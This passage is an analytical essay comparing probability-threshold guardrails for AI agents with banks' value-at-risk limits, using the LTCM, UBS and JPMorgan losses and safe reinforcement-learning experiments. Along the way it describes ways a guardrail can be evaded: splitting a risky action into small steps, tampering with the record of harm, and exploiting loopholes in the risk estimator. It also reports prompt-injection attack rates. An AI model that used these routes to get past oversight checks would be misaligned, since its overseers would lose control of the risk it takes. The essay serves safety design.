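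*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still treats harm as a yes-or-no event but changes the comparison. Its guardrail estimates the probability of harm, p, if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1−p)), by a set limit or more compared with withholding it.

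With a limit of 0.1, a release may raise the odds of harm by up to about 10.5%. If the probability of harm is 1 in a million without the release, this allows an increase of about 1 in 10 million. If the probability is already 10%, it allows an increase of 0.94 percentage points, about 89,000 times as much. The rule therefore allows the largest increases in risk in situations that are already dangerous.

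### A broken vase and a mass death

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm is above 1 in 1,000, and counts both property damage and loss of life as harm. It would block an action with a 2 in 1,000 chance of breaking a vase but allow one with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a million people. If the vase is worth $50, the expected harm is 10 cents for the blocked action and 500 deaths for the allowed one.

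The designers could reply that H should mean only catastrophe and that the threshold C should be much lower. If H is mass death and C is 1 in a million, the guardrail allows the action that may break the vase and blocks the other one. This is compatible with Bengio and colleagues' theorems, which hold for any yes-or-no definition of harm. But the guardrail then doesn't protect against lesser harms, however likely, and the designers have to decide which harms count as catastrophes.

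Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define catastrophe by degree. They also use a robot that knocks over a vase, as an example of an outcome that is harmful but hardly catastrophic. Their scale has two reference points:

- The baseline value V₀ is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent.
- The orthogonal value V₁ is the expected value of a future unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it is the future with the shortest description among those independent of these preferences.

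An agent's expected performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ V₀ − η × (V₀ − V₁).

If V₀ is above V₁, η measures the share of the benefit of human activity, or of other favourable conditions, that the agent undoes. The vase has an η close to zero, and an agent that leaves the world no better than an arbitrary arrangement of matter has an η of one.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one attractive and one repellent location. People have already moved the state close to the attractive location and would keep moving it closer if there were no agent. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from further improvement. An agent that keeps the state where it is would therefore be 0.47-catastrophic, although it destroys nothing. Marklund and colleagues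 acknowledge that a loss in this grid is not intuitively catastrophic, so they also consider a player who has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. Choosing the contents of every block at random would almost certainly leave no city, and a short program can describe that random choice but not the city.

A catastrophe-only definition leaves out the differences in severity that this scale captures. If H means undoing at least half of the benefits of human activity, the guardrail allows an action that is certain to undo 49% of them, and it treats losing 51% the same as losing everything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), written by the same researchers earlier in the year, uses a single cut-off. It defines performance as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between two reference values.

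The definition by degree does not replace the guardrail, because it applies to expected performance, where ordinary gains can offset a rare disaster. In the grid, an agent that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reducing the return to zero, and otherwise gets a return of 7.8, is only 0.0005-catastrophic. If its return in the other cases is 10% higher, its average is above the baseline and it isn't catastrophic at all. To screen individual actions, designers would have to apply the scale to each possible outcome and then decide how to weigh the bad ones. One option is to set stricter thresholds for more severe outcomes.

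*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes another Bayesian agent with a safety trigger based on expected value. The agent mostly follows the policy that maximises expected reward, but falls back on trusted mentor policies when the expected value drops to −1 or below. The severity of a harm affects such a trigger if the rewards reflect it, but large ordinary gains can again keep the expected value above the threshold despite a small chance of disaster.

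### Ten thousand small risks

A guardrail that checks each action separately can also allow a large total risk. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The same effect occurs over fewer actions in the exploding bandit, where even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate at C = 0.1. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would end in death 93% of the time.

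An agent can also get a risky action past the guardrail by splitting it into steps. With a threshold of 0.1%, the guardrail blocks an action with a 1% risk but allows ten successive steps that each carry a 0.1% risk.

The probability of harm is subadditive by the union bound, so this problem differs from VaR's failure of subadditivity, though it looks similar. The mistake is to apply the same threshold to every action regardless of how many there are, and the remedy is again to divide the total acceptable probability among the actions. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of harm over 10,000 actions can limit each action to a 1-in-a-million chance.

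*CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI risk, splits a total failure probability evenly across three kinds of risk and all future steps. With a total of 5% and 100 steps, the limit for each kind of risk is 1 in 6,000 per step. This limit also has to leave room for error in the estimates, so an estimator that may be wrong by more than 1 in 6,000 cannot guarantee that the total stays within 5%.

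*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that an even split gives the best guaranteed lower bound when that bound is a product over the steps. But the advantage is small. Dividing 10% equally over five steps guarantees 90.4%, while giving one step 6% and the others 1% each guarantees 90.3%. The paper notes that an uneven split may work better in practice if some steps are harder than others.

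A running budget allows such flexibility without a fixed plan. Let B be the total probability of harm that the operator will accept.

1. Before each action, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm, given everything that has happened so far. It allows the action only if the estimate fits within what remains of B, and then subtracts the estimate.
2. The estimates for the permitted actions therefore never add up to more than B, whatever the agent chooses to do.
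3. If no estimate is too low, the expected number of harmful actions is at most B. The chance of at least one harmful action cannot exceed that expected number.

With B = 1%, the agent could use half the budget on one risky database migration and still take 10,000 routine actions with a risk of 1 in 2 million each. A limit of 1 in a million per action would block the migration.

The budget must cover the whole period that matters to the operator. If a 1% budget resets every week, the chance of harm over a year can reach 41%. An agent that runs indefinitely needs ever smaller allowances, or it must eventually stop.

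The budget can also overstate the total risk. Suppose a theory with a weight of 1 in 10,000 implies that every action is harmful, while all other theories imply that every action is safe. The chance of any harm over 10,000 actions is 1 in 10,000. If harm is visible at once, one safe action refutes the theory, and later actions use none of the budget. If harm becomes visible only after a long delay, the guardrail deducts 1 in 10,000 for each action, and a 1% budget runs out after 100 actions.

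In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues recognise that risk accumulates and set separate limits for each release and for the whole deployment. If 100 releases each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, so a probability of 1 in a million becomes 2.2%. Bengio and colleagues say a real deployment must establish how the increases combine. They suggest a fixed share for each release or a running budget, but leave the details to future work.

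Some researchers now assess risk over an agent's whole sequence of actions. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) controls the risk of a complete sequence of tool calls, and notes that a high total can come from one severe step or several moderate ones. For instance, seven independent steps that each have a 5% risk of harm are together about as likely to cause harm as one step with a 30% risk.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines a budget shared across steps with a measure of severity. The system gives each step a risk score and subtracts it from the budget. Before the next step, it samples possible results and averages the worst ones, giving more weight to higher scores. It allows the step only if this average fits within the remaining budget. For an agent based on Llama 3 70B, the system reduced the success rate of attacks through the user's prompt from 87.75% without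 a defence to 43.5%, and that of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 45.5% to 13.95%.

Such a budget limits accumulated risk only if the system also subtracts for risks that caused no harm. Suppose the remaining budget is 10 and each step has a 0.1% chance of causing damage of 500. The average damage over the worst 5% of cases is 10, so the step fits the budget. If the system subtracts only the damage that occurs, the budget stays at 10 until the first disaster, and 1,000 such steps have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Pan and colleagues partly avoid this because they subtract a risk score for each step, based on features such as the tool and its arguments. The protection then depends on how well the score reflects harm that could have happened but did not.

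### When the guarantee itself fails

The bound for dependent data holds with probability 1−δ. In the remaining cases the guardrail may have dropped the true theory, and then nothing limits the harm from the actions it allows.

In a simple example, the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and a single rival has 99%. The true theory gives the first observation a probability of 1%, and the rival gives it 100%. If that observation occurs, the true theory's weight falls to about 0.01%. With δ = 5%, the designers may choose any α below 0.05%, so with α = 0.04% the guardrail drops the true theory. If both theories give the same probabilities for all later observations, its weight never recovers. If only the true theory predicts that a certain kind of action is lethal, the guardrail would allow every such action from then on, provided the resulting deaths are missing from the agent's observations,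 for instance because they occur much later. Bengio and colleagues use a similar pair of theories to show that their bound on the true theory's weight is essentially the best possible.

The paper also considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, observations cannot distinguish the theory that H means actual harm from the theory that H means recorded harm. A guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both theories under consideration, and can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the false record is evidence for the wrong theory.

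Under the theorem's assumptions, a permitted action's true probability of harm is at most C unless the guarantee fails, which happens with probability at most δ. The chance of harm from one permitted action is therefore at most C + δ. If C is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, the bound is 1.1%, nearly all of it from δ. For a sequence of actions with a running budget B, the bound is B + δ. It includes δ only once because the guarantee covers all times together, but for the same reason one failure can affect every later action.

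Lowering δ requires a lower α, which makes the guardrail more cautious. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, bringing δ down to 1 in 1,000 requires an α below 1 in a million. In the bandit, a guardrail with a very low α rejected nearly every action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with the possibility that an agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

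The 2026 paper has a different guarantee with the same limitation. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment. According to the theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share. If the share is 1 in a billion and the factor is 1,000, the probability is at most 1 in a million.

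Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly, and their argument doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The theorem limits how often training produces a dangerous predictor, but it counts a predictor slightly over the danger threshold the same as one far over it.

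### If all catastrophes are equally bad

The comparison with VaR fails if every catastrophe has the same loss M and nothing else counts as a loss. An action with a probability p of catastrophe then has an expected loss of pM. Its expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases is 100pM, if p is at most 1%. Ranking actions by probability, expected loss or expected shortfall gives the same order, so ignoring severity makes no difference. A designer who replaced a threshold of 1 in a million with the corresponding limit on expected shortfall would block the same actions.

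Human extinction is the clearest case. It can happen only once, so two actions that each risk it can cause a combined loss of at most M. The relevant probability is that at least one of them causes extinction, and a cumulative budget controls this probability directly.

The argument still holds approximately if catastrophes differ moderately in size. If their losses range from M to 10M, the expected loss lies between pM and 10pM, so choosing the action with the lower probability can be a mistake only if the two probabilities differ by less than a factor of ten. But if H covers everything from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion, that factor is 8 million, and we can infer little about the expected harm from the probability alone.

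The work of Marklund and colleagues gives some reason to think that catastrophes in one important class are similarly severe. A very capable agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences would tend to leave the world near the orthogonal value, whatever that goal was. For this threat, a guardrail that uses only probability loses little. But deliberate harm can be much worse than the orthogonal value, and many accidents would undo only a small part of what people have built.

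The events that designers would actually give a guardrail may be less uniform. One example in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. An actor just above that threshold and an actor that controls everything both count as H = 1. Designers can make the event more uniform by defining it more narrowly, but every outcome they exclude needs some other safeguard.

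## What happened when banks set limits by value-at-risk

Basak and Shapiro's investor and Armstrong and Brigo's trader are idealisations, but banks and funds have worked with real VaR limits since the early 1990s. Several lost far more than was likely under their models, and official inquiries have described some of these losses in detail. Not all of the losses are evidence against probability thresholds, because a firm can also lose money by estimating the probability badly.

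### From a daily report to a capital rule

Around 1990, Dennis Weatherstone, JPMorgan's chairman, asked his staff for a one-page report at 4.15 every afternoon on how much the bank might lose over the next day. VaR expressed the answer as a single number. In 1994 the bank published its method as RiskMetrics, and other firms adopted it. A bank could now compare a bond desk with a currency desk and give each a VaR limit. A trader who reached the limit had to reduce positions or ask for a higher limit.

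The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators agree on common rules, amended its capital requirements in January 1996. Banks could now use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. The tolerated probability δ was 1% and the period was ten trading days. Capital had to be at least three times the average VaR of the previous 60 days.

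For example, a bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million could multiply it by √10 to get a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million, and then had to hold three times that amount, about $95 million, in capital. The factor of three left room for errors in the model and for some losses beyond the quantile. But the factor was the same for a portfolio whose worst losses were slightly above VaR as for one whose worst losses were a hundred times as large.

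Regulators checked the models by counting the days on which losses exceeded VaR. With a correct model, this happens on about 2.5 of 250 trading days. A bank with five or more such days in a year faced a higher capital multiplier, which rose in steps to 4 at ten days. If VaR was $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $1 billion each counted as one such day.

### Separating bad limits from bad estimates

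Suppose a desk with a 99% VaR of $10 million loses $500 million in a day. This may be a severity failure, where the chance of losing more than $10 million was less than 1%, as estimated, but the loss was very large when it came. It may be an estimation failure, where the true chance was higher, say 8%. Or it may be evasion, where someone chose the position or the model because it made the reported VaR low.

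Estimation failures are not an argument against a threshold whose probability is known exactly, because better estimates would fix them. Severity failures would remain even with exact probabilities, as would evasion by traders who look for positions with large losses beyond the quantile. Evasion by changing the model, however, requires some doubt about which model is right, so it shows how difficult it is to keep an estimate unbiased when the people it restrains can influence it.

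A single large loss rarely shows which explanation is correct, and more than one may apply. The three cases below differ in what the firm held, how it measured risk and how quickly it lost the money.

| Case | Position | Measured risk | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | Over $125 billion in assets | 99% VaR of about $480 million a month, calculated from the fund's estimate of volatility | $1.8 billion in August |
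| UBS, 2007–08 | $50 billion of top-ranking mortgage securities | Treated as adding nothing to VaR | $21.7 billion |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | $157 billion of credit derivatives (net face value) | 95% VaR of $67 million a day, later corrected to $129 million | At least $6.2 billion |

### Long-Term Capital Management: a model fitted to calm years

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, so the Basel rules did not apply to it, but it managed its risk with the same kind of statistics. Many of its positions were convergence trades, which are bets that the prices of two similar securities will move closer together. These trades usually earn a little and occasionally lose a lot. The fund borrowed heavily to make the small gains worthwhile.

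*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by a group of US regulators, describes the fund's collapse. The fund earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which reduced its capital to $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its positions at the same size. About 80% of the positions on its balance sheet were in government bonds of the G7 countries. The danger came from borrowing. The fund had $125 billion in assets, more than $25 for every dollar of capital it held at the start of 1998.

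On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere sold risky or hard-to-trade securities and bought safe ones, so prices that LTCM expected to converge moved further apart in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month and ended it with $2.3 billion in capital. A further 1.8% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped that out.

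LTCM reportedly put the standard deviation of its daily results at about $45 million. If daily results were independent and Gaussian, the standard deviation over a month of 21 trading days would be about $206 million, and the August loss would be 8.7 standard deviations. A loss that large would then have a probability below 1 in 10^17, so it is much better evidence of a wrong model than of bad luck. The regulators similarly concluded that losses in individual markets greatly exceeded what models fitted to calmer periods had suggested, that markets moved together more than expected, and that the fund couldn't reduce its positions quickly because buyers had disappeared.

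LTCM's failure was therefore mainly one of estimation. In *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, blames the fund's reliance on short-term history and its concentrated risks. He adds that the fund used the same estimated variances and correlations to choose its positions and to measure their risk, which biases the measurement.

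The bias arises even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose ten trades all have a true VaR of 10, and the estimates are right on average but vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 6.9 on average. A fund that picks the trade with the lowest estimate will therefore underestimate that trade's risk by nearly a third on average, even though none of the ten estimates is biased by itself. Whenever the same estimates are used both to search for options and to approve them, the search favours options whose risk is underestimated, and this effect grows with the number of options.

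### UBS: positions that added nothing to VaR

Before the financial crisis, the Swiss bank UBS created and sold collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is backed by a pool of debts, in this case mostly bonds based on risky American mortgages, and is divided into layers. Losses must wipe out the lowest layer before they reach the next. The top layer, called super senior, loses nothing until every layer below it is gone, but can then lose much of its value very quickly.

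Investors considered super senior layers virtually free of risk, so the layers paid little interest. That made them hard to sell, and UBS kept them. According to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its inquiry, the bank's holding reached $50 billion before the crisis. UBS wrote down $21.7 billion on them, about half of its $42.8 billion in total write-downs. The inquiry confirmed the causes that UBS had identified in its own report to the regulator, a summary of which went to shareholders in April 2008.

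UBS relied on credit ratings and hedges to treat its super senior CDO positions as "VaR neutral". The positions then disappeared from key internal risk reports, which showed only the risk left after hedging. But for some positions, the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS's super senior write-downs came to 43% of its $50 billion holding. On a $1 billion position, a fall of that size would lose $430 million, and a 4% hedge would cover only $40 million of it, leaving the bank with a loss of $390 million. Other hedges were contracts with specialised insurers, who were more likely to default if the CDOs they insured lost value. UBS had not allowed for this either.

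*UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press summary of the bank's shareholder report, describes a VaR model and stress tests built on data from five favourable years. The bank's treasury department had also invested spare cash in highly rated securities that it expected to sell within a month at an acceptable price, but UBS had to write down $1.99 billion of them.

These are estimation failures, but VaR also ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold, and that may have mattered. A super senior layer loses nothing in nearly all cases and a very large amount in the rest, a pattern that a quantile limit handles badly. If the true chance of a collapse within ten days was below 1% in early 2007, even a perfectly estimated 99% VaR would have been close to zero. Nobody knows that probability, so we can't tell from the inquiry how much of the failure a better model would have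 prevented.

Whether the case also involved evasion depends on how one defines evasion. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers deliberately took incalculable risks for higher bonuses, or that risk controllers knew of the danger and ignored it. Managers believed the positions were safe and bought more of them in the second quarter of 2007. But the incentives all favoured larger positions. Super senior holdings needed little regulatory capital, the parent company lent to its trading businesses on favourable terms whatever they bought, and most business lines had no cap on the face value of such holdings.

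UBS's limits did restrain other activities. Before the crisis, the bank repeatedly rejected requests for higher risk limits and for approval of loans to heavily indebted companies. Its directors had also set ambitious profit targets for the investment bank. A business in this position can keep growing only where measured risk is low, and UBS later suffered its largest losses there. Basak and Shapiro's investor deliberately moves losses into the uninsured states, but profit targets and a limit can produce a similar result when everyone believes the estimates.

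The commission thought a cap on face value would have counterbalanced the weakness. Such a cap requires no probabilities, and it provides the maximum loss M used in the earlier bound on the expected overshoot. UBS had discussed limiting the growth of its balance sheet since 2005 but did not introduce firm limits until mid-2007.

### JPMorgan: a limit replaced by a more lenient model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank did not need for lending. In 2006 it began to trade credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The bank later described this portfolio as insurance against a credit crisis. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that the portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157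 billion by March 2012. The portfolio ultimately lost at least $6.2 billion, about 4% of its March 2012 net face value.

Here the VaR limit did give a warning. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the office and the bank over their VaR limits for four days, and the bank's most senior managers, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, received reports of the breach. The office's analysts had already concluded that its VaR model overstated risk, and the office quickly adopted a new one. The new model immediately halved the portfolio's VaR, which ended the breach and made room for riskier trades.

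The new model required error-prone manual data entry and contained mistakes in its formulas. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's task force blamed such operational errors for masking the losses. On 10 May JPMorgan went back to the old model, and the office's published average daily VaR for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million. The formula errors were an estimation failure, but evasion is the more important part of the explanation, because the office chose the new model while it was over its limit and the model brought it back under.

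The office tried to lower its risk-weighted assets as well as its VaR. Capital requirements depend on risk-weighted assets, and in December 2011 the bank had told the office to reduce them. Banks usually do this by selling risky assets, but the office bought more derivatives, which were supposed to offset those it already held, and the portfolio became larger and riskier. An analyst also pressed for classifying the trades in whatever way would give the lowest total for risk-weighted assets, and a colleague warned him not to write about it in emails.

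The office also had other indicators. It had limits on five measures of risk and exceeded all five in the first quarter. By the end of April it had exceeded them more than 330 times. One of the five measured sensitivity to small changes in credit prices, and by mid-April it was more than 1,000% over its limit. In February another measure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion within a year. Staff in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it was very close to the actual loss.

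The Comprehensive Risk Measure is also a quantile, which regulators set at the 99.9% level over one year. With this smaller δ and longer period, a quantile measure came much closer to the eventual loss. One close match may be partly luck, since the portfolio kept changing after February, but it is evidence against blaming the disaster on quantiles in general.

A daily VaR limit does not restrict losses that build up over many days. A desk with a daily VaR of $129 million can lose $100 million on each of 60 days, $6 billion in all, without ever exceeding it. Similarly, a guardrail that checks each of an AI agent's actions separately does not restrict harm that builds up over many actions.

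The office also concealed losses by valuing its derivatives at favourable prices within the range dealers quoted, although it had previously used prices near the middle. By 16 March it had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but using middle prices would have put them at $593 million. On 23 March the head trader estimated that the portfolio had lost between $300 million and $600 million, depending on the prices used, but the office reported a loss of $12 million for the day. Exceedances are counted from reported results, so a bank that understates its losses can make a bad VaR model look accurate.

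*JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*, a news report from May 2012, describes experts as divided over whether VaR contributed to the losses. The Senate's later findings support parts of both views. The old model gave a correct warning, and managers would have stopped the portfolio's growth in January if they had obeyed the limit. But the office then had a lower VaR figure, which made the additional risk look acceptable.

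### How often banks' losses exceeded VaR

Inquiries investigate disasters, so they can't show how often a VaR limit worked by making a trader reduce a position and avoid a large loss. Studies that compare banks' daily VaR with their daily results avoid part of this problem because they include ordinary days.

In *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien studied six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. At most of the banks, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on fewer than one day in 100, so the estimates were cautious on average. But the days when losses exceeded VaR clustered in the weeks after the Russian default, and some of these losses exceeded it by several standard deviations. If losses were normally distributed, those beyond a 99% VaR would exceed it by only about a third of a standard deviation on average.

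Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang found even more caution at the six largest Canadian banks. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (2008), they counted two exceedances in 7,354 daily results, when they would have expected about 74 if the 99% figures had been correct. One of several possible reasons for the overstatement is that banks add up the VaRs of separate desks without allowing for diversification.

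O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń found that VaR at large American banks was highly conservative before the financial crisis, but that exceedances during the crisis were too frequent and came in clusters. An average over a long period can hide such a change. If a bank has no exceedances in four years and 12 in the fifth, its losses have exceeded VaR on 12 of 1,250 days, or 0.96%. That satisfies a 1% limit, even though all 12 exceedances fall in the year when the bank can least afford the losses.

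These studies contain the best evidence of severity failure. A bank whose losses exceed VaR no more often than they should, but by several standard deviations, has kept to its threshold and still suffered large losses. The evidence is limited because a bank's daily results include fees and profits from trading within the day, which VaR leaves out. A bank's survival also depends on its total loss over weeks or months, which the daily comparison does not measure. Exceedance counts also don't measure what the banks would have done without limits, so the number of disasters that VaR prevented is unknown.

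### Would expected shortfall have given a better warning?

Defenders of VaR argue that replacing it with expected shortfall would have made little difference in the famous cases. The arithmetic largely supports them. A Gaussian model with LTCM's estimated volatility gives a one-month 99% VaR of about $480 million and an expected shortfall of about $550 million. LTCM's August loss was more than three times either figure. At UBS, positions that the bank treated as risk-free would have added nothing to expected shortfall. At JPMorgan, a model that halved every estimated loss would have halved both measures.

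Expected shortfall improves on VaR only if the model already includes the disaster. Suppose a UBS analyst in 2006 had assigned a 0.5% probability to a $20 billion loss on the super senior holdings, and expected no loss otherwise. VaR at 99% would still have been zero, while expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases would have been $10 billion. A manager who saw the second number would have had a reason to ask about the position. But UBS did not have that scenario, and its staff had rejected more severe assumptions as unrealistic.

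Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, had argued about this with Jorion in *Derivatives Strategy* magazine in 1997, before any of the three losses. Taleb called VaR charlatanism because it claims to estimate the probability of rare events from too few observations. He argued that a wrong number was worse than none, just as a pilot is safer looking out of the window than trusting a defective altimeter. He also thought false precision would encourage people to take risks with shareholders' and taxpayers' money.

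Jorion replied that an approximate measure is still useful. He thought the main benefit of VaR was that it forced institutions to think about risk in a structured way. To calculate it, a bank has to collect its positions from every desk, value them consistently and set up a department to check them. He accepted that VaR has limits and needs to be used with stress tests.

The three cases give each of them some support. LTCM's estimate was wrong in the way Taleb described, and at UBS confidence in a number helped keep people from looking more closely. At JPMorgan, though, the number was a useful warning until the office changed it. Taleb's main objection also applies to expected shortfall, which nobody can calculate reliably if nobody can estimate the probability of a rare disaster. The choice between the two measures then matters less than the fact that both depend on the model.

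### The Basel Committee's change of measure

In its first response to the crisis, in 2009, the committee kept VaR but required banks to hold additional capital for "stressed VaR", calculated from a year of severe market losses. This addressed estimation failures such as UBS's use of data from five favourable years, but stressed VaR still did not account for the size of losses beyond the quantile.

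In May 2012 the committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, citing VaR's inability to capture "tail risk". The standard it adopted in 2016 and revised in 2019 sets expected shortfall at the 97.5% level (δ = 2.5%). For a Gaussian loss, this is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 for a 99% VaR. The switch would therefore hardly change the capital required of a bank with Gaussian losses, but would raise it for a bank whose losses have fatter tails.

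The new rules also address the reliance on data from calm periods and the disappearance of buyers in a crisis. Banks must calibrate expected shortfall to a period of market stress. They must also assume that positions take between 10 and 120 trading days to sell, depending on the position, instead of ten days for all of them. These two changes respond more directly to what happened at LTCM and UBS than the switch to expected shortfall does. None of the three would prevent a bank from choosing a model that understates its risk, as JPMorgan's office did, so the standard also requires regulators to approve models desk by desk.

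The same standard still uses VaR to decide whether a desk may use its own model. A desk loses permission if, within a year, its losses exceed VaR more than 12 times at the 99% level or more than 30 times at the 97.5% level. Regulators prefer to count exceedances because an estimated average is much harder to test than a probability. *UBS logs three VAR breaches on legacy Credit Suisse positions* reports that, after taking over Credit Suisse, UBS recorded three exceedances in one quarter on the positions it had inherited. Two more would have raised its capital multiplier.

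Insurers in the European Union also still use VaR. The Solvency II rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year with a probability of 99.5%. Switzerland instead uses expected shortfall at 99% for its insurers.

Banks have been slow to move to the new measure, partly because governments do not want their own banks to face stricter rules than foreign competitors. Canada and Japan brought in the new market-risk rules for their large banks by 2024, and Switzerland followed in January 2025. In 2025 the European Union postponed them until January 2027. British regulators proposed that year to delay the part on banks' own models, which contains expected shortfall, until January 2028. American regulators proposed a version in 2023, reworked it after banks objected strongly, and had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

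## Experiments with policies trained under cost and tail limits

Researchers can't test whether UBS would have bought fewer mortgage securities in 2007 under a limit on expected shortfall, but they can train the same simulated agent many times under different limits and measure the results. Four studies from 2026 do part of this.

### How such an experiment works

An agent acts in a simulated world for a fixed number of steps, called an episode. Each step brings a reward and sometimes a cost, such as one point when a robot is inside a hazard. The loss L is the total cost of the episode. The usual rule is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a set limit, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*.

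Many algorithms enforce the budget by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. They raise the weight when the average cost is over budget and lower it when the average is under. To limit the probability P(L > c), researchers count each episode as 1 if its total cost exceeds c and as 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers estimates the probability of a breach, and every breach adds the same penalty whatever its size, as in the shortcut example. To limit expected shortfall, researchers apply the weight to the average cost of the worst episodes. After training, they run the policy on new episodes and record the distribution of costs.

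*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. If a policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, its average cost is 10, which is within budget. Its expected shortfall over the worst 10% of episodes is 100, four times the budget. The policy would also pass a probability threshold with c = 25 and δ = 10%.

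Because costs in these tasks are never negative, expected shortfall at 10% is at most ten times the average. A limit of 25 on the average therefore guarantees only that expected shortfall is at most 250. To guarantee an expected shortfall of at most 25, the average would have to be at most 2.5.

### Navigation and locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming measured expected shortfall for five standard algorithms that limit only the average cost. In the simplest navigation task, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards for 1,000 steps. They trained each algorithm three or four times and ran every finished policy for 100 episodes, again with a budget of 25:

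| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Expected shortfall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its average cost within budget, and its worst episodes exceeded five times the budget. The other four did not meet the limit they were trained under. In two harder navigation tasks, expected shortfall was between 246 and 455.

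Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter limit, including two that respond directly to expected shortfall. As they increased the penalty on cost, the reward fell towards zero while expected shortfall stayed above about 130. None of the 17 policies they measured this way came within budget. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty on danger also discourages the task. This explains the lost reward better than it explains the remaining cost. A robot that starts outside the hazards and never moves would have no cost, so the learned policies were evidently worse than doing nothing.

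Results differed on locomotion tasks, where a simulated animal or walking robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs one point of cost for each step above a speed limit. An algorithm that penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs kept expected shortfall within budget in every training run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it did so in four of five runs and narrowly exceeded the budget in the other, with an expected shortfall of 28.3. On the HalfCheetah task, it earned a reward of 2,868 and incurred no cost.

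Penalising the tail was not necessary for this success. On the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested a version that penalised average cost instead, it was just as safe and earned at least as much reward. Training a standard algorithm with a lower budget for average cost, of 5 or 10, also produced some policies with an acceptable tail, although they did only one training run per setting.

Their explanation is that a policy can control its tail only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, a locomotion task, all 200 episodes in one test were safe, with a median reward of 2,931. In one navigation task, safe episodes earned almost nothing, and in another only 7% of episodes were safe. The explanation fits all eight tasks, but every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task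 could be responsible.

### Fewer breaches and larger losses

A smaller experiment in the same study comes close to the comparison between policies A and B. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in the simplest navigation task and trained one policy for each number:

| Hazards | Average reward | Episodes over budget | Expected shortfall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 10% | 40.9 |
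| 2 | −0.4 | 6% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 38% | 82.3 |
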